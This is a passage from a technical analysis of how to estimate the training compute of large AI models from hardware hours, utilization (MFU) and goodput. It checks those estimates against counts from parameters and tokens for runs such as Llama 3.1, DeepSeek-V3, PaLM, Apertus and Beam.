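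ByteDance's 97% comes from a three-month run of a model with more than 70 billion parameters. Wan and colleagues also studied incidents across 778,135 training jobs of all sizes over three months. Most incidents produced a clear error message, but about 10% were hangs, in which a job stops making progress without crashing. The software may not report a hang until a 30- or 60-minute time limit has passed. One hang took engineers more than an hour and a half to diagnose.

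Another 17% of incidents were deliberate restarts, mostly to change the code or the data. These take time but can make up for it later in the run. ByteDance's engineers repeatedly installed faster software during the 70-billion-parameter run, and MFU rose to 1.25 times its initial value. In a one-month mixture-of-experts run, it rose to 1.58 times its initial value. An MFU measured late in such a run would overstate the average, even if goodput were perfect.

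Beam has the lowest figure, 77.0%, partly because Reflection uses a strict definition. Reflection counts only kept steps and treats the 1.7 days when the cluster was doing other work as lost. Excluding those days would raise the figure to about 83%.

Multiplying the median restart time by the number of restarts would miss most of the time Beam lost. The run lost about 5.0 days in total. It restarted 103 times, with a median of 9.7 minutes until the first new step, and 103 restarts of that length would take only 0.7 days. Subtracting that and the 1.7 days of other work leaves about 2.6 days for repeated steps and for outages much longer than the median. Several power failures made the whole fleet unusable, and a software bug made some network faults look like hangs.

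Beam's goodput also changed during the run. It was 73.2% until Reflection relaunched the job for the last fifth of the steps with several fixes, including better fault detection and a different checkpoint frequency. It then rose to 92.3% over 3.4 days. Reflection published both figures, but reporting only the later one would have made the run look much more reliable than it was.

Kokolis and colleagues estimate an ETTR of about 0.9 for high-priority jobs on 2,048 to 4,096 GPUs that ran for more than two days. They observed the interruptions and waiting times but assumed that each save and each restart took five minutes and that checkpoints were saved at the best interval, so the estimate is only partly based on measurement.

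### Slow chips

A chip that slows down without failing can also slow the whole run, because every synchronous step lasts until the slowest chip finishes. If one chip takes 25% longer than the rest, thousands of others wait for it, and the step takes up to 25% longer. Training continues and the developer keeps every step, so the slowdown lowers MFU but doesn't change goodput.

Slow chips are hard to find because the delay they cause often looks like slow communication. Meta built tools for Llama 3.1 that flagged suspicious exchanges between GPUs, and engineers could usually find the slow chip by checking a few of those exchanges. ByteDance traced one drop in MFU to a diagnostic tool that had removed a limit on the GPUs' clock frequency, which unexpectedly slowed them down.

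Problems other than faulty chips can also slow training. *TrainMover* cites a study, Falcon, in which competing programs and network problems slowed language model training by about 35% on average. Heat has a smaller but regular effect. Llama 3.1's training speed varied by 1% to 2% over the day because higher midday temperatures affected the GPUs' clocks.

An average MFU over all steps includes these slowdowns. An MFU measured over a few dozen normal steps probably misses them, and multiplying it by goodput doesn't correct for that.

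### Silent data errors

Sometimes a faulty chip produces a wrong result without reporting an error, a problem engineers call silent data corruption. The mistake spreads to every copy of the model when the chips average their gradients. Training may continue for hours before engineers notice a sudden jump in the loss (the measure of prediction error) or an invalid number.

Silent errors are a small share of interruptions. Meta attributed six of Llama 3.1's 419 unexpected interruptions to them. In the later 32,000-GPU job, numerical problems and silent errors together caused 37 interruptions, or 5.5% of the total. Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, but each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, the values of 32 neighbouring parameters, out of 2 trillion, suddenly jumped by more than 10 million.

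These errors can waste more computation than a crash because the developer may have to discard every step since the fault began. On earlier large runs, Google sometimes took many hours to find the faulty machine and then had to repeat many possibly corrupted steps. For Gemini 2.5, the software immediately repeated any step with suspicious measurements and compared the results from each chip. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, so the checks added very little computation, and 6% of those repeats revealed a real hardware error. Engineers could usually exclude a faulty chip within minutes.

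Testing machines offline is less reliable. Wan and colleagues found that Nvidia's diagnostic tool detected only 70% of the GPUs with this problem. Google has moved some of the checking into the hardware. Its Ironwood TPU, released in 2025, repeats a random sample of operations in otherwise idle slots. Jouppi and colleagues say this doesn't slow the chip.

### Steps computed and then discarded

Failures, silent errors and deliberate rollbacks all cause chips to compute training steps that don't contribute to the final model. Whether to count these steps depends on whether "compute used" means all the computation the chips did or only the part that produced the final model.

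Discarded steps count toward training compute if the term means the operations the chips executed, but not if it means the operations the model required. To estimate the required operations, an analyst should multiply the peak compute for the elapsed time by MFU and goodput. Executed operations also include recomputed activations, so the multipliers are instead HFU and the share of time the chips were computing, whether or not the developer kept the result.

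Suppose 10,000 H100s are reserved for 100 days and average 40% MFU while running, without recomputation. With Gemini 2.5's shares of computing time and discarded steps, the totals would be:

| What the estimate includes | Multiplier | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Kept steps | 0.40 × 0.892 | 3.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| All computed steps | 0.40 × 0.934 | 3.19 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| The whole period, as if the run never stopped | 0.40 | 3.42 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

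Discarded steps add only 4.7% to the total for kept steps in this example. They would matter more if the developer abandoned a long stretch of training. A developer who trains for 60 days, discards the last 15 and repeats them does 25% more work than the model required.

Counting only kept steps suits legal thresholds, while counting all executed steps suits estimates of cost or energy, for the same reasons as with recomputation. The criterion for total compute in *What Carries Forward?* best fits a count of kept steps, because it covers the compute "used to train the final model". The chip counters that Pedersen and colleagues use would record discarded steps as well as kept ones.

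If a developer's accelerator-hours exclude the time when the job was stopped, the analyst should correct only for discarded steps, multiplying the hours by the share of computed steps that the developer kept. If the hours include downtime, as Google's chip-hours for PaLM do, the analyst should apply the full goodput correction.

Some reports mix training time with allocated cluster time. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists GPU-hours for each stage of training on H200s and excludes discarded runs and retries. But the 4,977 hours for its long-context stage are allocated cluster time, which includes start-up and recovery. That stage is about 9% of the 53,227 hours listed, so even if half of its hours were downtime, the total would be less than 5% too high.

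## Choosing a utilization figure when none is reported

When a developer reports accelerator-hours but not utilization, an analyst has to assume a value. Epoch AI has used defaults of 30%, 35% and 40% over the years and now treats 30% to 50% as typical of large runs. These figures come from a small number of runs, and several recent runs fall below 30%.

### Where the defaults come from

Epoch AI's 2022 guide recommends assuming 30% utilization for large language models and 40% for other networks. In a document version of the guide, Epoch AI's researchers say they are "uncertain about what utilization rate is best". They relied on published figures, their own tests, and guesses from Ajeya Cotra, who wrote a 2020 draft report forecasting AI timelines, and Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI.

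| Evidence in the guide | Utilization | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's draft report | 10% with little optimization, 25% for large, optimized projects | Subjective estimate |
| GPT-3 | 25% | Published figure |
| OpenAI's *AI and Compute* | 33% | Assumption |
| GShard, a Google translation model | 39% | Published figure |
| Biderman, for language models on A100s | about 40% | Expert opinion |
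| Nvidia's Megatron-LM tests | 43–52% | Measurement |
| LaMDA, a Google dialogue model | 56.5% | Published figure |
| Image-classification networks on one GPU | 30–75% | Measurement |

At least two of these entries are too high. The 25% for GPT-3 looks like a misreading of 25 TFLOP/s. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) divides that speed by the V100's peak of 125 TFLOP/s and gets 20%. The Megatron-LM figures include recomputed activations, and without them the range is about 32% to 39%. With these corrections, 30% looks like a better default for language models than 40%.

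The guide recommends a lower value for language models because large models have to exchange data among many chips, while a small model can fit on one. But small models can also have low utilization. *Mecellem Models* (2026), a report on Turkish language models for legal text, gives a median MFU of about 20% to 21% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 18.7% for one with 4 billion. The developers trained them on up to 400 H100s. The MFU figures exclude time spent on checkpoints and validation.

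When a developer doesn't report utilization, Epoch AI now estimates it using comparable models from about the same period. This is better than a fixed default if published figures exist for similar runs, but those figures tend to come from developers with good results to report.

### Little evidence of a trend

If utilization were rising steadily, a default from 2022 would now be too low. For *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), Cottier, Rahman and colleagues collected data on 276 notable models published between October 2015 and December 2023, taking utilization from the original publications where possible. Published figures don't always define utilization the same way. For example, Cottier and colleagues give BLOOM an MFU of 48%, based on a speed of 150 TFLOP/s on A100s. If that speed included full activation recomputation, the MFU would be 36%.

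Epoch AI found that utilization grew by a factor of 1.1 a year among 22 models, with a 90% interval of 1.0 to 1.2. At the central rate, a 30% default from 2022 should have risen to 44% by 2026. The interval allows anything from no change, which would leave the default at 30%, to roughly a doubling, which would raise it to 62%.

The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* disputes an estimate that system optimizations had made training up to 20 times more efficient. It argues that the utilization of large runs varied by less than a factor of two over six years, because growing communication overhead offset most of the gains from better software. Published values vary somewhat more, from 21% for GPT-3 to 55% for MegaScale. But Llama 3.1 and Beam both came after MegaScale and had lower utilization, so there is little reason to raise the default just because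 a model is recent.

### How wide a range to allow

Epoch AI's 2023 cost study used 35% utilization, the average of 30% and 40%, for every system, with a 90% interval of 10% to 60%. The lower end allows for unreported runs with utilization below GPT-3's 20%. The upper end is the same distance from 35% and slightly above LaMDA's 56.5%.

The study modelled utilization with a normal distribution, in which values 25 percentage points above and below the average are equally likely, but the resulting errors in compute differ in size. If the true utilization is 10%, an estimate based on 35% is too high by a factor of 3.5, but if it is 60%, the estimate is too low by a factor of only 1.7. A normal distribution with this spread puts about 1% of its probability below zero, so a simulation has to discard or adjust those samples.

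The 10% to 60% interval fits reported figures better than the 30% to 50% range. It includes MegaScale's 55% and Beam's 12%, which covers its whole pre-training period. The narrower range excludes both, as well as GPT-3 and the Mecellem models.

Epoch AI's database expresses uncertainty more simply, with three confidence labels that correspond to 90% intervals with factors of about 3, 10 and 30.

| Label | Factor either way | Range around an estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP | What puts an estimate there |
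|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵ | The developer reported the compute or every factor, or only utilization is missing |
| Likely | 10 | 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ | Another important detail is ambiguous, such as the number format of Med-BERT |
| Speculative | 31 | 3.2 × 10²³ to 3.1 × 10²⁶ | Key inputs, such as training time and hardware, are mostly guesses within a plausible range |

GPT-4 is an example of a Speculative estimate, because Epoch AI had to work out its hardware and training time from secondhand reports.

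The label covers a model's training compute, parameter count and dataset size, and reflects the least certain of the three. A model can therefore be labeled Speculative because its dataset size is uncertain, even if its training compute is well known.

If only utilization is missing and the 30% to 50% range is right, the factor of three is wider than necessary, because that range extends only a factor of 1.3 either side of 39%. The extra margin covers some runs with unusually low utilization.

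### How errors combine

The chip count and the duration are often uncertain too. Suppose an analyst is 90% confident that the chip count is within a factor of 1.2 of the truth, the duration within 1.5 and the utilization within 1.6. A utilization estimate of 32% would then have a range of 20% to 51%.

Multiplying the three factors gives 2.9, but the estimate would be that far off only if all three errors were at their limits in the same direction. If the errors are independent and log-normal (their logarithms follow a normal distribution), the combined factor F is:

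ln F = √((ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + (ln f₃)²)

- (ln 1.2)² = 0.033 for the chip count
- (ln 1.5)² = 0.164 for the duration
- (ln 1.6)² = 0.221 for the utilization
- √(0.033 + 0.164 + 0.221) = 0.647, so F = e^0.647 = 1.9

F depends mainly on the largest error, which here is the error in utilization. Knowing the exact utilization would reduce F from 1.91 to 1.56, while knowing the exact number of chips would reduce it only to 1.86.

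In a 2023 study, Epoch AI combined the uncertainties in its inputs by simulation, which also works when some inputs are not log-normal. It drew 10,000 samples of hardware price, training compute, hardware lifetime and utilization. The first three were uncertain by a factor of two, and utilization had an interval of 10% to 60%. The resulting 90% interval ran from 0.2 to 5 times the central cost estimate. Setting every input to its most extreme value would have given a range of 0.07 to 28 times.

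### When errors are correlated

The formula no longer holds if one error makes another more likely. For example, a press report that exaggerates a project could overstate both the number of chips and the duration. Errors can also offset each other. If repeated failures made a run longer than the analyst assumed, its average utilization over the whole period was probably lower than assumed.

The table shows the most extreme cases for the same three factors. Most real cases would fall somewhere in between.

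| Relationship between the errors | Combined factor |
|---|---|
| All independent | 1.9 |
| Chip count and duration always wrong in the same direction | 2.1 |
| Duration and utilization always wrong in opposite directions | 1.2 |
| All three always wrong in the same direction | 2.9 |

Errors can also be correlated across models. An analyst who applies 40% to a hundred models when the true average is 30% will overestimate their total compute by a third, and adding more models won't reduce that error. Growth rates are more reliable because a constant percentage error cancels out. For this reason, Epoch AI was more confident in its projected growth of training costs than in the projected costs themselves. But if utilization changes over time, a fixed default will miss the effect of that change on growth.

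### An unknown number format

An unknown number format needs different treatment because there are only a few possible values. On an A100, the peak is 312 TFLOP/s in BF16 and 156 in TF32, and no format has a peak halfway between them. Suppose a developer trained a model on about 2,000 A100s for about 60 days without stating the format. With a utilization of 32% and the same uncertainties as before, the two cases are:

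| Format | Estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1.04 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 5.4 × 10²³ to 2.0 × 10²⁴ |
| TF32 | 5.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 2.7 × 10²³ to 9.9 × 10²³ |

Averaging the two estimates gives 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which implies a peak of 234 TFLOP/s that the chip doesn't have in either format. Reporting both estimates avoids this and shows that the factor of two between them comes from not knowing the format, which a single line in the developer's training code could reveal. If one format is more likely, the analyst can give a probability for each.

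### Testing the defaults on recent runs

The 40% default works well for Llama 3.1 but not for several other recent models. A value of 2 in this table means the default would give twice the true compute for the time the chips were running.

| Run or test | With a 40% default | With a 30% default |
|---|---|---|
| Beam, steady running | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Beam, all executed steps | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Mecellem, 4 billion parameters | 2.1 | 1.6 |
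| Llama 3.1 on 16,384 GPUs | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 test on H100s | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 test on GB300s | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The DeepSeek-V3 tests come from *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a report on Nvidia's training software. The software reached 368 TFLOP/s per GPU (37% of the chip's 16-bit peak) on H100s with 8-bit arithmetic, 1,048 (42%) on GB200s and 1,233 (49%) on GB300s. These speeds are probably close to the best a mixture-of-experts model of this kind can do, because the tests forced the router to spread tokens evenly among the experts, which rarely happens in a real run.

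Applying the default to reserved hours makes the error larger. For Beam's 21.9 days of pre-training, a reasonable-looking default of 40% gives 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the European Union's legal threshold of 10²⁵. The count from parameters and tokens is 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 3.3, slightly more than Epoch AI allows for its Confident label.

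### Do frontier developers do better?

One argument for a 40% default is that frontier developers tune their largest runs much more carefully than most teams do. If utilization was normally distributed across the 608 H100 jobs that Pedersen and colleagues studied, about two thirds of the jobs were below 30% and only one in twelve was above 40%. A frontier developer's main run could well be more like the best of these jobs than the average one.

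Developers also have a strong financial incentive to keep utilization high. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware and energy for GPT-4's final training run cost $40 million. At half the utilization, the same run would have needed twice the chip-hours and cost about $40 million more. That is enough to employ about 120 researchers and engineers for a year at the study's assumed median cost of $330,000 each.

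Beam is a counterexample, since it reached only 21% utilization even though Reflection put considerable effort into its efficiency. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the company combined many small operations, kept the exchange of data among experts on the fastest links and avoided activation recomputation during pre-training. Beam was Reflection's first open-weight model, so a more experienced developer might have done better. But even an experienced developer might not find the best settings, since *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* describes an exhaustive search of the possible configurations as infeasible for models of this size.

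The argument about tuning is a good reason not to use a fleet average of 20% or 25% for an expensive final run. For large dense models, published runs such as Llama 3.1 support a value near 40%. The evidence is weaker for mixture-of-experts models, because most of the high values come from tests of training software, and Beam, a production run, had much lower utilization. These models therefore need a wider range with a lower midpoint than dense models do.

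### A procedure for choosing a range

The following steps give a range for MFU, so the resulting estimate excludes recomputed activations.

1. Identify the chip and look up its dense 16-bit peak.
2. Check the number format. If the run used 16-bit arithmetic, or a mix of 16-bit and 8-bit, keep the 16-bit peak. The ranges below already allow for the 8-bit runs, whose developers mostly reached 37% to 49% of that peak. If the run might have used 32-bit arithmetic, calculate a separate case for it.
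3. Choose a starting range from the model's type and scale.

| Type of run | Starting range | Midpoint | Factor either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large dense model | 30–50% | 39% | 1.3 |
| Large mixture-of-experts model, or unknown type | 15–50% | 27% | 1.8 |
| Small model spread over many GPUs | 13–45% | 24% | 1.9 |

4. Adjust for the chip if necessary. The range for large dense models comes mostly from A100s and H100s. For a 16-bit run on GB200s, it should be about a quarter lower, and on AMD's MI300X about 40% lower, because those chips sustain a smaller share of their peak. The mixture-of-experts range needs no such correction for Blackwell chips, since most of its evidence comes from them.
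5. Find out whether the accelerator-hours include downtime. If they do, multiply the MFU by goodput. Large runs have reported goodput of 77% to 97%, which has a midpoint of 86% and a factor of 1.12 either way. If the hours cover only the time the chips were running, skip this step.
6. Combine the remaining uncertainties with the formula for independent errors, or by simulation if some errors are correlated.

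The starting ranges are judgments based on a few published runs, not statistical intervals. Each midpoint is the geometric mean of the two ends of its range.

*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) uses the relationship in step 5 in reverse, dividing the FLOP a model requires by MFU and goodput to get the hardware compute a run consumes. It sets goodput to 1, which ignores downtime. An analyst who did the same with reserved hours would overestimate compute by 3% to 30% for the reported range of goodput.

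For Beam's pre-training, an analyst who knew only the hardware, the model type and the 21.9 days would start from the 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP available at peak speed and calculate:

- 27% MFU × 86% goodput = 24% elapsed-time utilization
- 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP × 24% = 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- A combined factor of 1.85, from 1.8 for MFU and 1.12 for goodput

The range is 3.4 × 10²⁴ to 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Beam's actual count of 3.2 × 10²⁴ is slightly below it, even though Beam was one of the runs used to set the starting range, because slow restarts and lost time made its utilization unusually low. The estimate is about twice the actual count, but assuming the default 40% utilization gives more than three times the count. The default also puts the pre-training just above the 10²⁵ threshold, while the range gives it only about a 10% chance of exceeding the threshold.

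## Comparing the estimate with a count from model size and data

Reflection published Beam's hardware, active parameter count and number of training tokens, so the hardware-based estimate can be compared with a count of operations. Many developers of open models disclose enough for both methods. The comparison can reveal a wrong chip count, peak performance figure or token total, but only if the inputs to one method didn't come from the other.

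### When agreement is guaranteed

Over a whole run, model FLOPs utilization is:

MFU = (FLOP per token × tokens) / (N × T × P)

Multiplying both sides by N × T × P gives:

N × T × P × MFU = FLOP per token × tokens

The left side is the hardware-based estimate and the right side is the architecture-based count. If U is the run's own MFU over all its accelerator-hours, the two sides are equal by construction. An analyst who mistakenly doubled the number of chips would get half the MFU, and the two sides would still match. For example, Beam's utilization of 12% over the whole 21.9 days came from the token count, so multiplying it by the peak compute returns the 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to calculate it.

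The circularity is harder to see when the derived number is a duration. *Astronomia ex machina* (2022), a review of neural networks in astronomy, estimates the energy used to train GPT-3. It divides OpenAI's total of 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP among 10,000 V100s and gets about 311 hours, which corresponds to 28 TFLOP/s per chip. Someone who later found the figure of 3.11 million V100-hours and multiplied it by 28 TFLOP/s would recover OpenAI's total almost exactly, however long GPT-3 took to train.

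The comparison is a real test when the hours come from a job scheduler or a bill, and the utilization comes from a speed that the developer measured separately. Instead of assuming a utilization, the analyst can then solve for it:

implied utilization = architecture-based count / (accelerator-hours × 3,600 × P)

Implied utilization is the average share of peak throughput at which the chips must have run if the figures for parameters, tokens, GPU-hours and peak throughput are all correct. An analyst can compare it with the developer's reported MFU or, if there is none, with the utilization of similar runs.

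### Three large runs

Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and PaLM all have published hours and MFU. The counts below use 6 FLOP per active parameter per token.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 405 billion | 37 billion | 540 billion |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion | 780 billion |
| Architecture-based count | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
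| Accelerator-hours | 30.84 million (H100) | 2.664 million (H800) | 8.40 million (TPU v4) |
| 16-bit peak per chip | 989 TFLOP/s | 989 TFLOP/s | 275 TFLOP/s |
| FLOP available at peak | 1.10 × 10²⁶ | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | 8.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Implied utilization | 35% | 35% | 30% |
| Reported MFU | 38–43% | 39% or 44% | 46.2% |

In all three cases the implied utilization is lower than the reported one, but the reasons differ.

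### Llama 3.1: attention and lost time

The GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 come from Meta's model card, which Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* catalogue page reproduces. Meta's total of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, equals 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, so it appears to leave out the part of attention that grows with sequence length. Nvidia's benchmark instructions for the same model give 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for one sequence of 8,192 tokens, or 2.65 × 10¹² FLOP per token, which is 9% more than 6 × 405 billion. Counting attention this way raises the implied utilization from 35% to 38%.

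Lost time probably explains most of the rest. Meta measured 400 TFLOP/s per GPU on 16,384 GPUs. If the whole run had gone at that speed, the hours would divide up like this:

| Use of the time | H100-hours |
|---|---|
| Operations on parameters | 26.3 million |
| Attention operations | 2.4 million |
| Remainder | 2.1 million |
| Total on the model card | 30.8 million |

The remainder is 7% of the total, which fits Meta's statement that effective training time was above 90%.

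This reconciliation assumes that Meta's 400 TFLOP/s includes attention to the whole sequence, as Nvidia's count appears to. If Meta counted no attention operations, the remainder grows to 4.5 million hours, or 15%, which is more than the reported lost time can explain. Post-training could then account for the difference, since the model card doesn't specify which stages its hours cover. Accounting for the part of the run that used 8,192 GPUs at 430 TFLOP/s each would make the remainder larger. Accounting for the last stage would make it smaller, because its sequences had 131,072 tokens, and at that length the PaLM formula gives up to 2.3 times as many operations per token as the simple rule.

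Activation recomputation is an unlikely cause here. Meta trained on 8,192-token sequences without it, so MFU and HFU should have been about the same for most of the run.

An analyst could also make the mistake of including hours spent on other models. The card's total of 39.3 million H100-hours covers three models, so dividing the largest model's operations by that total gives a plausible but incorrect implied utilization of 27%.

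The two smaller models are harder to explain. Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and the card lists 7.0 million H100-hours for the 70-billion-parameter model and 1.46 million for the 8-billion-parameter one, which implies utilizations of 25% and 14%. Attention is a larger share of the work in smaller models, but counting all of it raises these figures only to about 29% and 18%. If all three models had run at 40%, the hours left over would be about 4.2 million for the largest and 0.95 million for the smallest. If those hours were spent on post-training with the same data, they should be roughly proportional to model size, so the largest model would have about 50 times as many as the smallest, rather than about four times as many. Meta probably trained the small models less efficiently, or its hours for them include proportionally more additional work.

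### DeepSeek-V3: attention and the choice of peak

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.664 million GPU-hours for pre-training on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The simple count implies a utilization of 35%.

Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, published a more detailed count and a measured speed. They put the training cost at about 250 billion FLOP per token for sequences of 4,096 tokens, compared with 222 billion under the simple rule. For the whole run, that makes:

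- 250 × 10⁹ FLOP × 14.8 × 10¹² tokens = 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- 3.7 × 10²⁴ / 9.5 × 10²⁴ = 39%

The measured MFU was 38.94%, so the gap disappears.

Attention accounts for almost all of the extra operations. Zhao and colleagues also give an MFU of 43.73% that counts attention to the whole sequence instead of only to earlier tokens. Since the training speed is the same for both figures, the full count must be about 280 billion FLOP per token. The 30 billion difference is half of the attention operations. Subtracting the other half from 250 billion leaves about 220 billion for everything else, very close to 6 × 37 billion.

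The close match is weaker evidence about the hours than it looks, because DeepSeek seems to have calculated them from the training speed instead of adding up the time the cluster was in use. The technical report gives 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, and multiplying that by 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly the published total of 2,664,000. The speed that Zhao and colleagues measured, 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 GPUs, also works out at 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens. The comparison therefore confirms the operation count and the peak, but it can't reveal any downtime. On 2,048 GPUs, the published hours come to 54 days. DeepSeek says that pre-training took less than two months and needed no rollbacks, so the lost time was probably no more than about a tenth of the total.

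Choosing the wrong peak would have a much bigger effect. DeepSeek did much of the training in FP8, and against the H800's 8-bit peak of 1,979 TFLOP/s the implied utilization is only 17%. Comparing that with the reported 39% would suggest that more than half of the GPU-hours were unaccounted for. Zhao and colleagues state that they used the BF16 peak, which is consistent with their numbers, since 432 TFLOP/s divided by 43.73% is 988 TFLOP/s.

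In an outside check, *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) worked in the other direction, from model size to hours, and predicted 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours for DeepSeek-V3. It reported remarkably good agreement with the 2.8 million hours DeepSeek gave for all stages. But the predicted FLOP is 22% below the detailed operation count, and the implied speed of about 320 TFLOP/s per GPU is 16% below the measured speed. These errors partly cancel in the GPU-hours, which are the operation count divided by the speed per GPU.

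### PaLM: a gap that lost time only partly explains

PaLM has the largest gap of the three. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives PaLM's training compute as 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, calculated from parameters and tokens. *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (2022) gives the exact total of 8,404,992 chip-hours.

At the reported MFU of 46.2%, the model's operations would have taken 5.5 million chip-hours. That leaves 2.9 million, or 35% of the total, unexplained. The total includes some downtime and repeated steps, which must account for part of the gap. But a loss of 35% would be high compared with the 3% to 23% reported for other large runs.

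Counting attention adds only about 1% to PaLM's operations, because its layers are very wide and its sequences were only 2,048 tokens long. The 336 hours on only 3,072 chips can't explain the gap either. Even if the chips had done no useful work in those hours, the remaining 7.4 million chip-hours would imply a utilization of only 34%.

The most likely remaining cause is that the average MFU was lower than 46.2%. Google reports that figure for training on 6,144 chips, and it may describe steady running with the largest batches. If Google used smaller batches early in training, as many developers do, the average over all steps would have been lower. A goodput of 80% and an average MFU of 37.5% would produce the implied 30%, but no published figure confirms this combination.

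PaLM shows how an estimate can be far off even when every input comes from the developer:

| Utilization applied to the 8.4 million chip-hours | Compute | Compared with the count |
|---|---|---|
| 57.8%, PaLM's HFU | 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.9 times |
| 46.2%, PaLM's MFU | 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.5 times |
| 35%, a default | 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.2 times |

The default utilization gives the best result only because it happens to be lower than the reported MFU. The reported figure is accurate for the steps it describes, but the chip-hours cover more than those steps.

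### One run with two sets of hours

The Swiss language model Apertus allows a more direct measurement of lost time because its developers described the same run with and without overheads. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports a layer-by-layer count of 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP for training the 70-billion-parameter version. This is 7% higher than the 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that the simple rule gives for 15 trillion tokens.

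The training took about 6 million GPU-hours on GH200s, excluding downtime, which implies a utilization of 32%. Including overheads, it took about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, or 8.8 million GPU-hours, which implies 21%. The second percentage is lower only because its total includes overheads, which took up about a third of the time. That share is rough because both totals are rounded and the project used "up to" 4,096 GPUs.

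A loss of this size makes PaLM's gap seem less unusual. An analyst who found only the 90-day figure and assumed 32% utilization would overestimate Apertus's compute by almost half.

### Causes of a mismatch and their sizes

Most of the causes in these runs lower implied utilization by between a few percent and a third. Larger gaps usually mean that an input is wrong or that the hours include other work.

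| Cause | Effect on implied utilization |
|---|---|
| The hours include lost time | 3–23% lower in most published runs, about a third lower for Apertus |
| The hours include later training stages that the count leaves out | 4% lower for DeepSeek-V3 |
| The hours include experiments | 17–75% lower |
| The count leaves out attention | 1% lower for PaLM, 8% for Llama 3.1 405B, 11% for DeepSeek-V3 |
| The peak is for 8-bit arithmetic, or includes sparsity | Half as high |
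| The count uses total parameters instead of active ones | 18 times too high for DeepSeek-V3, 21 times for Beam |

The figure for later stages comes from DeepSeek's 119,000 GPU-hours of training on longer texts and 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training. The range for experiments comes from Cottier and colleagues, who estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final training run. They based that range on evidence from GPT-3, OPT, BLOOM and Meta's infrastructure, so it may not apply to newer models.

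The table omits recomputation because it lowers implied utilization and MFU by the same proportion. It creates a mismatch only if the developer reported HFU.

Several small effects can multiply into a sizable gap between the reported MFU and the utilization implied by the simple count. Suppose a run has an MFU of 40% with attention counted. If 10% of its hours were lost, another 4% went to post-training and the simple count misses 8% of the operations, the implied utilization is 0.40 × 0.90 × 0.96 × 0.92, or 32%. A gap of this size is therefore normal and doesn't show that any published number is wrong.

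The count from model size and data can also vary between sources. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* lists 5.46 × 10²³ FLOP for Gopher, while Heim, in an online comment, gives 6.3 × 10²³, about 15% more. Their figures for Chinchilla, a later DeepMind model, differ by only 3%.

Estimates can differ more for small models with large vocabularies. Epoch AI gives the example of the original 2017 transformer, which had 213 million parameters and 7.5 billion training tokens. Adding up the operations layer by layer gives 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, while the simple rule gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸, which is 38% more. The difference comes mainly from 62 million embedding parameters, which only the simple rule includes.

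### How well the methods agree across models

Systematic comparisons are scarce. For its 2022 guide, Epoch AI calculated both estimates for a few models with enough published detail, and the two estimates differed by at most a factor of 1.7. This is encouraging, but well-documented models are probably easier to estimate by either method than others.

Few models have enough published data for this comparison. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* could obtain GPU-hours for only 234 models, or 26% of those in Epoch AI's database, and it needed a fallback method for 103 of them. A useful comparison also requires parameter and token counts from a separate source.

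The growth rates Epoch AI found for chip numbers, training time and chip speed also agree with the growth in recorded compute. But an error by the same factor in every estimate wouldn't change the growth rate, so this agreement is only weak evidence that the estimates for individual models are accurate.

The runs described so far are a small, informal sample. The last column compares a hardware-based estimate that assumes 35% utilization for every run with the count from parameters and tokens.

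| Run | Implied utilization | Estimate at 35%, divided by the count |
|---|---|---|
| ImageGPT (iGPT-L) | 4–9% | 3.9–8.8 |
| Beam, whole period | 12% | 2.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25% | 1.4 |
| Apertus 70B, without downtime | 29% | 1.2 |
| PaLM | 30% | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 35% | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 1.0 |
| *Deep Ignorance* | 41% | 0.9 |
| Neurograf, five models | 45% | 0.8 |
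| LLaMA 65B | 48% | 0.7 |
| LaMDA | 88% | 0.4 |

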